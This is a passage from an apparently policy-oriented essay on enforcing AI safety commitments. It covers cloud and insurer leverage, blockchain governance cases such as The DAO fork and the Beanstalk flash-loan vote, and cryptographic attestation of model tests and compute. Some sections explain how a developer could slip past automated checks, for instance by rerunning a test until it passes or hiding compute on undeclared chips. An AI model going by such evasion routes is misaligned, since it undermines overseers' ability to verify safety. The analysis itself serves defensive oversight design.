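| Cloud provider | Computing power for training and running models | Use another provider or its own data centers |
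| Chip supplier | New chips and technical support | Keep using the chips it has, or buy a rival's |
| Insurer | Cover for damage to others | Bear the risk itself, unless a law or contract requires insurance |
| Large customer | Revenue | Sell to someone else |
| Government buyer | Public contracts | Rely on commercial sales |

Cloud providers could act fastest. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because of posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline immediately and took about a month to return with another host. But Parler was a small customer, whereas a frontier developer may account for billions of dollars of a provider's sales and have contracts with several providers. Refusing to sell a developer new chips would take longer to work, and neither measure could recall a model whose weights were already public.

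Large customers could make safety evidence a condition of purchase, as some companies already do with cybersecurity. A bank can test how well a model answers its staff's questions, but it has little ability or commercial reason to check whether the developer tested the model for dangerous biological knowledge. Government buyers have more reason to ask for safety evidence and more expertise, but they may want something other than safety. In early 2026 the US Defense Department used its power to exclude suppliers against Anthropic, labeling the company a supply-chain risk because it refused to lift limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

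### What an insurer would pay to prevent

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a direct financial reason to want fewer of them. They can inspect a company before covering it, charge careless companies more, and refuse to pay if a company breaks the policy's conditions. For AI, they would have few past claims to base prices on, though records of smaller incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, could help.

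Catastrophes are a harder problem because an insurer pays nothing above its policy limit. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A precaution that removed the danger would save the public $10 billion in expected losses, but the insurer only $10 million. If the precaution cost $100 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to require it. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the rare disasters people fear most from frontier AI.

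A mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's would give each developer a reason to watch the others. The developers would have to agree to create it, and careful firms might not want to share risks with careless ones. The insurer would also have only a handful of members, so a single catastrophe could exhaust its funds.

### When the gatekeeper is an investor or a rival

Many of the companies best placed to exclude an AI developer have invested in one. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and also sold it computing power. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and is one of its main cloud providers. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned to use Nvidia's chips.

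Suppose a cloud provider owns 20% of a developer worth $500 billion. If a suspension reduced the developer's value by a tenth, the provider would lose $10 billion on its shares, as well as the lost sales. A browser maker that excludes a certificate authority faces no comparable loss. The provider would have a strong reason to accept the developer's explanation of a failed test, or to avoid asking about the test.

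A provider that competes with a developer can gain from suspending it. Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells competing models. If it suspended Anthropic over a safety violation, customers might move to Google, and outsiders would reasonably wonder whether the violation was serious or a pretext. But Google would also lose computing sales and might hurt its own investment, so it is hard to predict which way it would be biased. If several providers agreed to suspend a developer together, the developer would find it harder to go elsewhere, but a joint refusal by competitors can itself violate antitrust law. King and Lenox cite the same legal risk as one reason the chemical association could do so little to its members.

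A provider could limit its discretion by agreeing in advance to suspend service if a named outside body confirmed a specified violation. The clause would keep a provider that competes with the developer from suspending service on a pretext, and one that has invested in the developer from overlooking a violation. But it would be hard to get anyone to sign it, because a provider that insisted on the clause could lose the developer's business to one that didn't. If a government required every provider to include it, the penalty would then depend on a statute.

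## Rules enforced by code, from the DAO exploit to 2026

A cloud provider that has promised to cut off a developer can still back out. Software can remove that choice by holding money in advance and applying the penalty automatically. People have since 2015 run such rules on Ethereum, a blockchain that stores programs as well as payments. A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of computers keep and update together, so no single party can change an entry unnoticed.

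A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when a stated condition is met. For example, two people could each put $100 into a contract that pays the $200 to whoever predicted tomorrow's temperature more closely. Neither has to trust the other to pay, and neither can stop the payment. But the contract needs an outside data feed, called an oracle, to get the temperature, and if the feed is wrong, the contract can pay the wrong person.

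Ethereum enthusiasts summed up the attraction as "code is law". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had popularized the phrase in 1999 to warn that software constrains people much as laws do, but its designers are unelected. The enthusiasts used it to promise that a program would do exactly what its code specified, and that no judge, official or company could change the result.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. The German startup Slock.it wrote its framework. In April and May 2016, investors sent it about 12 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $150 million, in exchange for tokens. Anyone could propose a project, and token holders voted on whether to fund it, with one vote per token. If enough of them voted and a majority agreed, the software would pay the project. Under the fund's published terms, the code overrode any description of it in ordinary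 language.

The DAO required a turnout of at least 20% to spend money. Investor turnout on its proposals never reached 10%, according to *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

An investor could leave only by "splitting", which meant creating a smaller copy of the fund, called a child DAO, and moving their share into it. The money then had to stay there for 27 days. The delay inconvenienced honest investors, but it later made the repair possible.

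### How the attacker withdrew the same deposit repeatedly

Suppose a contract holds 1,000 ether and a customer has deposited 10 of them. When the customer asks for a withdrawal, the contract takes three steps:

1. It looks up the customer's balance, which is 10.
2. It sends the customer 10 ether.
3. It changes the balance to zero.

On Ethereum a customer can be another program, and receiving ether can make that program run. An attacker can therefore write a program that requests another withdrawal each time it receives a payment. The second request arrives after step 2 but before step 3, when the recorded balance is still 10, so the contract sends another 10. After 30 requests the attacker has 300 ether from a deposit of 10. The contract reaches step 3 and sets the balance to zero only after the last of these payments.

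The DAO's split function had this flaw. Ethereum limited the attack to around 30 nested requests, but the attacker got around this by moving the tokens to a second account just before the contract erased the balance. The attacker could then move them back and start again.

Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented the theft in the example. The real code was harder to fix because one function called another, and each looked safe on its own. Slock.it had already corrected the order in one function for a planned update, but an attacker could still have exploited the updated version.

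People had known about this type of flaw for more than a week before the attack, according to CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions*. On June 12, Slock.it announced that the flaw did not put any of The DAO's money at risk. The attack began five days later. Even the designer of the programming language had reviewed the code, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). The blog's researchers had called for a moratorium on The DAO in May.

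The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. WithSecure (2016), a security company, valued it at about $53 million. The price of ether fell from $21 to $15 within hours of the news, according to Finextra's *DAO hack sparks crypto currency panic*, so the stolen ether had been worth about $76 million before the drop.

### The repair

The stolen ether was in a child DAO, where the attacker couldn't spend it for at least 27 days. On the day of the attack, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016) proposed using that time for a "soft fork", a change that makes the network's rules stricter. Miners, the operators whose computers added new entries to the blockchain, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would freeze the money without reversing any transactions. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained that approved accounts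 could later return it to its owners.

The soft fork had its own flaw. Ethereum users pay a fee for the computing their transactions require. Under the new rule, a miner would run a transaction, discover that it touched the frozen money, and discard it without collecting the fee. Anyone could then have swamped the miners with heavy calculations for free. Lange (2016) warned of this in *Security Alert* on June 28, and the developers abandoned the plan. Volunteers had meanwhile used the attacker's method to move most of The DAO's remaining ether out of reach.

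The other option was a "hard fork", a change that older versions of the software would reject. It would move all the ether from The DAO and its children into a new contract, from which investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 tokens. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supported development, said the decision wasn't its to make. But it also published Geth, the most widely used Ethereum software, so it had to choose whether to switch the fork on by default. On July 15, Wilcke (2016) announced in *To fork or not to fork* that an online poll called Carbonvote would determine the default. The count took place about a day later.

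Each ether counted as one vote. According to OpenSea's *theDAO Fork*, the fork won by 3.96 million votes to 0.57 million, a majority of 87%. Buterin later put turnout at 4.5%, so the votes in favor represented less than 5% of all ether.

Miners also had to decide whether to support the fork. Ethpool, a mining pool, polled its members and found 65% opposed. The pool supported the fork anyway, because the other large pools were doing so and its members would have lost their income on an abandoned chain.

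The fork took effect on July 20, 33 days after the theft. About 85% of miners adopted it, and roughly 12 million ether moved to the recovery contract, Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). Investors withdrew about 43% of the money within hours, according to CoinDesk's *DAO stakeholders begin withdrawing their ethers*. A minority kept running the old software. Their chain, which did not reverse the theft, became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork had the same balance on both chains.

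### Whether the community should have reversed the theft

Opponents of the fork argued that The DAO had worked as written. No separate document described what the code was supposed to do, so Hacking Distributed doubted that anybody could call the attack a hack. "The hacker read the fine print better than most," the post observed. It added that the developers would hardly have given the attacker's money back if the attacker had lost it through a misunderstanding. The post also asked how smart contracts would be better than paper ones if people could undo them, although it did not think letting the thief win was a good outcome either.

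Supporters thought it absurd to let one person keep the savings of thousands because of a misplaced line of code. They also worried about the thief's future influence over the network. Ethereum was planning to replace miners with validators, whose influence is proportional to the ether they deposit, and the thief would have held more than 4% of all ether. According to OpenSea, some people also expected regulators to step in if the community did nothing.

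People also disagreed about who was making the decision. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, thought developers had too much influence over which software people ran, even if they couldn't force anyone to run it. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, he wanted a proper vote to reduce that influence. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention by a small group of technically and economically influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by going along with it. Dissatisfied investors had no appeal procedure. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) asks who would be responsible if voters approved a fork based on false information, since nobody can technically undo it.

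The fork was probably the fairer result for The DAO's investors, but it didn't establish a rule for later cases. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether worth about $150 million. A proposal to release the ether lost a coin vote the next year, and the owners never got their money back. No written principle explained why they fared worse after an accident than The DAO's investors had after a theft.

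### The SEC's report

After investigating The DAO, the SEC (2017) concluded in July 2017 that its tokens were securities, the legal category that includes company shares, because investors had put in money expecting profits from the work of others, namely Slock.it and a group of "curators" who screened proposals. The token holders' voting rights didn't change this, because the holders were scattered, mostly anonymous, and could vote only on proposals that the curators had let through.

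Anyone selling such tokens in the United States therefore had to register the sale or qualify for an exemption, even if the fund was automated. The SEC brought no charges over The DAO, but its warning undercut the idea that a fund could escape regulation by having no managers, because the investigators had identified people doing the managers' work.

### Buying and borrowing votes

Many later projects let token holders change the software by vote, which could give them a lawful way to correct mistakes. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that only a small share of holders voted in each of the organizations it examined, understandably, since one small holder's vote almost never changes the outcome. Low turnout leaves control with the largest holders, known as whales, whose interests can differ from those of ordinary users, as Han (2025) explains in *A Review of DAO Governance*.

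In April 2022, an attacker used borrowed money to take control of Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency. Beanstalk's rules allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out an emergency proposal one day after its submission. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's money and, a day later, took out about $1 billion in "flash loans". These loans need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction, or the whole transaction fails. The attacker used the loans to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loans, all in a few seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept around $76 million.

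A project can block this attack by counting only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared. Compound, a lending service, had that protection in July 2024, but it didn't stop a group that had gathered its votes in advance. The group, which called itself the Golden Boys, proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product it had designed. The proposal passed by about 682,000 votes to 634,000, with 10 million tokens in existence. Opponents could have defeated it with another 49,000 votes, or about $2.4 million worth of tokens.

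Critics called the Compound vote an attack, while the group described it as an investment. The software had no rule to distinguish the two. Compound's rules imposed a two-day delay before a successful proposal took effect, and in that time the group agreed to cancel the transfer in exchange for a promise to develop a product that would pay token holders. Beanstalk had no such delay. When it relaunched, it gave up automatic voting and let a small group of people approve changes.

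Buterin had anticipated this difference in his essay. People can ignore a bought result if the vote only advises them which software to run, but nobody can exclude the bought votes if the result takes effect automatically. Carbonvote, which was advisory, excluded accounts belonging to known exchanges, which might otherwise have voted with their customers' ether.

### Audited code that failed

Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, had gone through about ten audits by several respected security firms. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from it by exploiting the way it rounded numbers.

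Rounding an amount down by one unit is harmless in a pool of a million units, but in a pool of nine it is an 11% error. The attacker first reduced pools to a handful of the smallest possible units, then made dozens of trades in a single transaction, each rounded in the same direction. This made each pool's recorded value far too low, and the attacker bought its shares at that price. The vulnerable version of Balancer had been running since 2021, and neither the auditors nor four years of public scrutiny had prevented the loss.

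Auditors had also examined Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, before a thief took about $223 million from it in May 2025. A faulty check on very large numbers let the thief deposit almost nothing and receive credit for an enormous sum.

These cases don't show that audits are useless, because nobody hears about the thefts that auditors prevent. Simply comparing audited and unaudited projects would also be misleading, because projects that hold more money are more likely both to pay for an audit and to attract thieves. In autumn 2026, an audit of another project, Plether, found 18 critical flaws, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026). Still, an exchange's code is short and entirely open to inspection, and its designers know what it is supposed to do. If experts can miss a $120 million error there, a certificate for a frontier AI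 model deserves less confidence, because nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading its code.

### Who can stop a blockchain

When prevention fails, the people who run a blockchain can sometimes intervene, as they did with The DAO. After the Cetus theft, Sui's validators, who numbered just over 100, froze about $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the thief's accounts. The thief had already moved the rest to Ethereum. Validators with about 91% of the voting power then voted to change the software so that the frozen money could be moved without the thief's signature.

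Berachain's validators went further that November and halted their entire network. An exchange on it had copied Balancer's code, including the rounding flaw, and about $12.8 million was at risk. No one could make any payment on the network until the validators had installed a fix. The person who had taken the money described himself as a friendly hacker and returned it.

In April 2026 a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO and moved some of it to Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. Token holders elect Arbitrum's 12-member Security Council, which has emergency powers. *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Hack* (Ellis, 2026) reports that nine members voted to freeze the money there. Griff Green, a council member who had helped rescue The DAO's ether ten years earlier, said the decision followed "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical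 and political".

Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council replaced one of the network's main contracts, used the new version to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's account, and restored the original, all in one operation. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the council can't spend the ether, worth about $71 million, because only a further decision through Arbitrum's governance can release it.

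| Case | Who decided | What they did | Amount secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Developers and miners, after a poll with 4.5% turnout | Rewrote balances after 33 days | About 12 million ether, including all that the attacker took |
| Cetus on Sui, 2025 | Just over 100 validators | Froze accounts, then moved the money | About $162 million of $223 million |
| Berachain, 2025 | Validators | Halted the network | Nearly all of $12.8 million |
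| Kelp DAO on Arbitrum, 2026 | Nine of 12 elected council members | Moved the money to a frozen account | About $71 million of $292 million |

Each intervention helped the victims, and the recent ones were much faster than a court would have been. But the same powers could be used to take money from an innocent person. An expelled broker can appeal outside FINRA, but someone whose account Sui's validators froze by mistake would have to persuade the same validators, most of whom are companies that answer to investors or customers elsewhere. Arbitrum's arrangement is better in this respect because its rules name the decision makers in advance, require nine votes, and leave the final decision to others. Still, token holders elect the council, so an account holder who owns no tokens has no vote.

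### Ooki, Tornado Cash and Mango Markets in court

American courts have had to decide whom to hold responsible when software carries out the rules. The founders of a trading service, bZeroX, handed control of it to token holders in 2021 and told them that the transfer would protect it from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the resulting Ooki DAO for offering illegal trades, delivering the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. In June 2023 a federal judge ruled that the DAO counted as a "person" under the law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down. Because nobody came to defend the DAO, other courts may not find the reasoning persuasive.

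The government did worse against Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' ether so that outsiders can't trace it. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued in *Van Loon v. Treasury*. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that the sanctions law covers property, and that contracts nobody can own, change or switch off are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and in April a lower court barred it from reimposing them.

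Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts later put its own users at risk. On December 6, 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that the cryptography behind it was no longer secure. White's *Assume it's cooked* reports that one of them thought there was a "material chance" that an attacker could drain it with a single forged proof. Tornado Cash held about $491 million. Because the contracts couldn't be fixed, the Foundation could only tell people to withdraw their money. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

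The criminal case against Avraham Eisenberg came closest to a test of "code is law". In October 2022 he traded with himself on an exchange called Mango Markets to push up the price of its token, then borrowed about $116 million against his inflated holdings and didn't repay it. He publicly defended this as a legal trading strategy. Mango's token holders approved a deal under which he returned about $67 million. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but the trial judge threw out the convictions in May 2025. Prosecutors had brought two of the charges in the wrong place. On the third, wire fraud, the judge found that Eisenberg hadn't lied to Mango, because the software had no rule against what he did and didn't require him to promise repayment.

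An overseer that relies on code alone could face the same defense. A developer that found a way to get an unsafe system through an automated safety check could argue that it had met every condition in the program. That argument would be harder to make if a written rule stated the purpose of the check.

### Losses and bug bounties up to 2026

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $3.8 billion in thefts in 2022, $1.7 billion in 2023, $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. Basis Desk reports that another tracker, DefiLlama, counted $8.84 billion across 377 incidents in the first 11 months of 2026. DefiLlama had counted $2.69 billion across 134 incidents in the same months of 2025.

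Flaws in smart contracts caused about half the incidents in 2026 but only 5% of the losses, or roughly $440 million. A single theft from Binance, a conventional company that runs a cryptocurrency exchange, accounted for more than $6.3 billion. Excluding that theft, contract flaws would account for about 17% of the losses. In November, 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million lost, as Rivas (2026) reported in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*.

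Thieves often attack the systems around the code. Chainflip, a service for swapping currencies, divided its signing key among 150 validators so that at least 100 had to cooperate to make a payment. An attacker still obtained a valid signature and took $12 million, according to White in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. In December 2026 another attacker forged a price update for the lending service Hydration, whose software then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. The attacker borrowed against it and took $2.23 million. In both cases the contracts may have followed their rules while acting on an improperly obtained signature or a forged price.

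Defenders of code-based governance reply that faults come to light faster under it than under any agency. Bernard Madoff's fraud continued through 16 years of complaints to the SEC. Outsiders watched The DAO lose its ether in real time, and researchers published an explanation of the attack within a day. Many projects also pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws. Researchers using Immunefi, a platform for these rewards, found 37 critical flaws in live software in November 2026, up from six a year earlier. Of the 37, 19 directly endangered users' money. Immunefi's head of security gave AI much of the credit. Projects paid $13.7 million for critical flaws from January to November 2026, more than twice the amount for the same months of 2025.

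This is an advantage over brokerage regulation, where only FINRA and the SEC can see most of the evidence. However, it works only for faults that appear in public code, and thieves can read the code too. The flaw in The DAO was public before the attack. Bounties are also small compared with thefts. The 207 researchers who received bounties for critical flaws got an average of about $66,000 each, while the median theft took about $400,000. Most researchers are presumably honest, but a project that relies on bounties also relies partly on the threat of prison to deter theft.

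### A safety deposit for an AI developer

Suppose a frontier AI developer put $1 billion into a smart contract that would confiscate the money if the developer released a model without passing a certain safety test. The contract would impose the penalty once it received the result, and the developer could not avoid it by lobbying a board or winning a rival's vote. This would remove some of the doubt about whether an industry body would punish its own members.

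This certainty would be expensive for the developer because a contract, unlike FINRA, can take only money that it already holds. If the developer could otherwise earn 20% a year on its money, the deposit would cost it $200 million a year even if it never broke a rule, so few developers would volunteer.

Someone would also have to report the test result, and that person would have the most power in the scheme. Signed records from the developer's own hardware could make the report harder to fake. But a contract written in January might still reward a developer for passing a test that researchers had discredited by June.

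The repairs to The DAO and Cetus were possible because the stolen property was an entry in a record that the community controlled, so changing the record returned the money. If a developer released a dangerous model's weights, confiscating its deposit would not retrieve the copies. A contract would therefore be more useful for stopping a release than for punishing one, for instance by withholding a key that the developer needed to deploy the model. A fault in the contract could block a safe model or let a dangerous one through, so someone would need the authority to override it. Arbitrum's rules suggest limiting that authority by letting a named panel pause a release for a fixed number of days while a public agency or a court decides what happens next.

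## What technical attestation can and cannot prove about an AI developer

A smart contract that holds a developer's deposit is only as reliable as the test result it receives. Technical attestation could make that result harder to fake. It combines three older tools: cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and trusted execution environments.

### Hashes, signatures and sealed chips

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common standard, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Hashing takes little compute, and at one gigabyte a second, a computer can hash a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes.

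A developer can use a hash to commit to a model without revealing it. If it publishes the hash on Monday and hands over a model on Friday, the auditor can hash the model and confirm that it is the same one. But hashes don't show how similar two models are. Rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes the hash, and so does swapping in a different model.

The owner of a private key can use it to digitally sign a statement, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the statement, the check fails. The signature proves only that the signer had the private key, so someone who steals the key can sign false statements that pass the check.

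A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The chip encrypts the enclave's memory to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The chip also hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. This process, called remote attestation, lets someone elsewhere check which software the enclave is running, provided they trust the chip's maker.

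### One attested safety test

Suppose a developer wants to prove a model's score on a safety test without giving the auditor its weights. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret, because the developer could train the model to answer them. In the procedure that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the test goes like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions, and the developer settles on a model. Each side's hash commits it to its choice.
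2. The chip starts an enclave from software that anyone can inspect. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, and the chip signs a statement containing the public key and the hash of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor check that statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave hashes what it has received, runs the test and produces a single score.
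5. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log, much like the one that browser makers use for website certificates.
6. An outsider checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with the earlier commitments.

The developer and the auditor never see each other's secrets, and an outsider doesn't have to trust either of them about the score. The developer can then serve the model to customers from another enclave, which runs only a model whose hash matches that of the tested one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the customer's question, the model and the score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score could take that statement to a regulator.

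A signed score proves that a run took place, but the developer may have run the test more than once. A model's output is partly random, so its score can vary between runs. If an unsafe model had a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that ran the test 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. The log therefore needs an entry when each test begins, so that outsiders can see the runs that produced no published score.

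### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's enclaves. Those enclaves ran on ordinary processors, so the team had to compress the model to a quarter of its usual size. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the enclave with the same type of processor without an enclave and with a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

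| | Enclave | Same processor, unsealed | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the measured rates, a test of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) would cost $580 and take 63 days on a single machine in the enclave, compared with $12 and 14 hours on a GPU. Most of the gap came from doing without a GPU. Sealing the processor slowed it by only about 10%, although it more than doubled the cost because the enclave needed a larger machine. A frontier AI developer could easily pay $580 and divide the work among many machines.

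If a compressed model does worse than the full model on a knowledge test, it might also do worse on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and so look safer than the model the developer sells. A secure enclave can sign a statement that it made the compressed model from the full one, but people still have to judge whether the compressed model is similar enough to the full one to be tested in its place.

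GPUs with enclaves would remove much of this problem. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that these GPUs could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary GPU use. At the time, however, Nvidia's GPU enclaves could not span several chips, and a frontier model doesn't fit on one chip. Nvidia designed its next generation, Blackwell, to extend the protection across several chips.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

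A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The developer first commits to the weights. Its software then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold.

A checker can test such equations at random points instead of repeating the whole calculation. Two different polynomials of degree one million, for example, can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker picks a point at random from 10³⁸ possibilities, the chance of mistaking one for the other is at most 1 in 10³².

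Producing the proof is much slower than running the model, but the gap is shrinking. *Sable* (2026) reports a system that needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model takes 15 to 24 seconds. At the rate of zkLLM, a 2024 system, it would take about 16 minutes. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights.

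FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide them and works on a much larger model, Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes. Proving a single token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 58.8 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026). A multiple-choice test needs only one token per answer, so one GPU could prove 1,000 answers in about 16 hours. That is practical for an occasional safety test, but far too slow for a service that answers millions of people or for a test in which an AI agent works for hours.

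*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rated these proofs as still needing research and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. It described existing demonstrations as limited to small models. FlashProve has made that description outdated, but the survey's point about the cost of proving every reply still holds.

*Maverick* describes a check that takes less computation, for a customer who uses a model on someone else's server. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers, and the client can check a result with a secret summary of the table. Suppose the table has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The client secretly chooses the multipliers 2 and 7 and combines the rows in advance into 2 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, 4) = (23, 32). For the input (5, 6), the correct answer is (17, 39). When the server returns it, the client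 checks that 2 × 17 + 7 × 39 and 23 × 5 + 32 × 6 both equal 307. If the server returned (18, 39) instead, the first sum would be 309 and the check would fail.

For Llama 4, the client stores only 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no extra work. But this kind of check convinces only the person who holds the secret numbers, because anyone who knew them could make up a wrong answer that passed. A regulator could use it for its own inspections but couldn't publish the result as proof for others.

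### Records of training and chip use

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose a developer saves its model after each of 1,000 stretches of training and publishes the hash of each saved copy. An inspector later picks 50 stretches at random, repeats them and compares the results. If the developer falsified 50 of the 1,000, the inspector has about a 93% chance of picking at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 5%. The inspector needs the training data and a twentieth of the original computation, and has to tolerate small differences in the results because chips round numbers differently.

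Cryptographic proofs could reduce an inspector's work and keep the data private. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a proof that a developer trained a model on a particular authorized dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training on 512-token samples. The proofs took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Preparing the commitment to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters.

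*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers proofs of fine-tuning in which a small set of extra weights adjusts a finished model. Proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds, and a laptop could check the final proof of a whole run in 0.18 seconds. At that pace, proving a run of 10 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a frontier model, would take one machine about 2,600 years. A large developer could spread the work over thousands of machines, but proving changes to all the weights would take roughly ten times as much work, and a larger model would add to that.

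Hardware could also report how much computing a developer has done. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cross the threshold in about 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would take more than nine months. If every chip kept a signed count of its operations, a regulator could add up the counts.

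The regulator can't tell from the counts alone what the chips were doing, because a chip answering customers' questions can be as busy as one training a model. It would have to combine the counts with other evidence, such as how much data moved between the chips, since a large training run requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly.

Hashes, signatures and operation counts add so little computation that they can be used with models of any size. GPU enclaves are the most practical way to run a full safety test on a frontier model. Zero-knowledge proofs can now cover short tests on a large open model, but no published system can prove a frontier training run from start to finish.

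### What a regulator would want to know

A regulator would have to use these records to answer questions about the developer. The table covers six likely questions, starting with the one best answered using attestation.

| Question | What attestation can show | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model take this test? | The exact model, test and score | Unrecorded attempts; a compromised chip |
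| Is this the model that customers are using? | That a given reply came from the tested model | Servers outside the scheme; new tools or instructions added to the same model |
| Did training stay under a limit? | The computing done on listed chips | Unlisted chips |
| Is the company using an untested model internally? | Which models ran on listed chips | Unlisted chips; copies of the weights elsewhere |
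| Would the company stop if a test failed? | Only that software withheld one particular copy of the model | The developer's other copies; a change of mind |
| Is the model safe? | A score on a particular test | Everything the test leaves out |

A chip's signature can prove that a computation happened, but proving that one never happened requires a complete list of the places where it could have run, which the chips cannot supply. If a developer with 100,000 H100s left 1% of them off its declaration, those 1,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one, so internal use would be even easier to hide.

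Some of the danger also comes from internal use, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that harm can arise even if a company never offers a model to outsiders. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and reserves the highest for audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. It describes the top two as not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

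A record of past computing can't show whether a developer will stop, because that is a future decision. A developer could partly bind itself by keeping a model's decryption key in an enclave that releases the key only after the model gets a passing score. But the developer may have another copy of the weights on its own machines, where it trained the model.

A missing record is also ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). American organizations did vet the model. A public log of attested tests would have shown at once that the British test was missing, but not whether the American tests were an adequate replacement.

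### When the suspect owns the chip

Anyone who relies on an attestation must trust the company that made the chip. That company controls the keys used to authenticate its hardware, so it could attest to a test that never took place, or a government could order it to do so. The chip maker may also have a stake in the result. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, both have financial ties to Anthropic.

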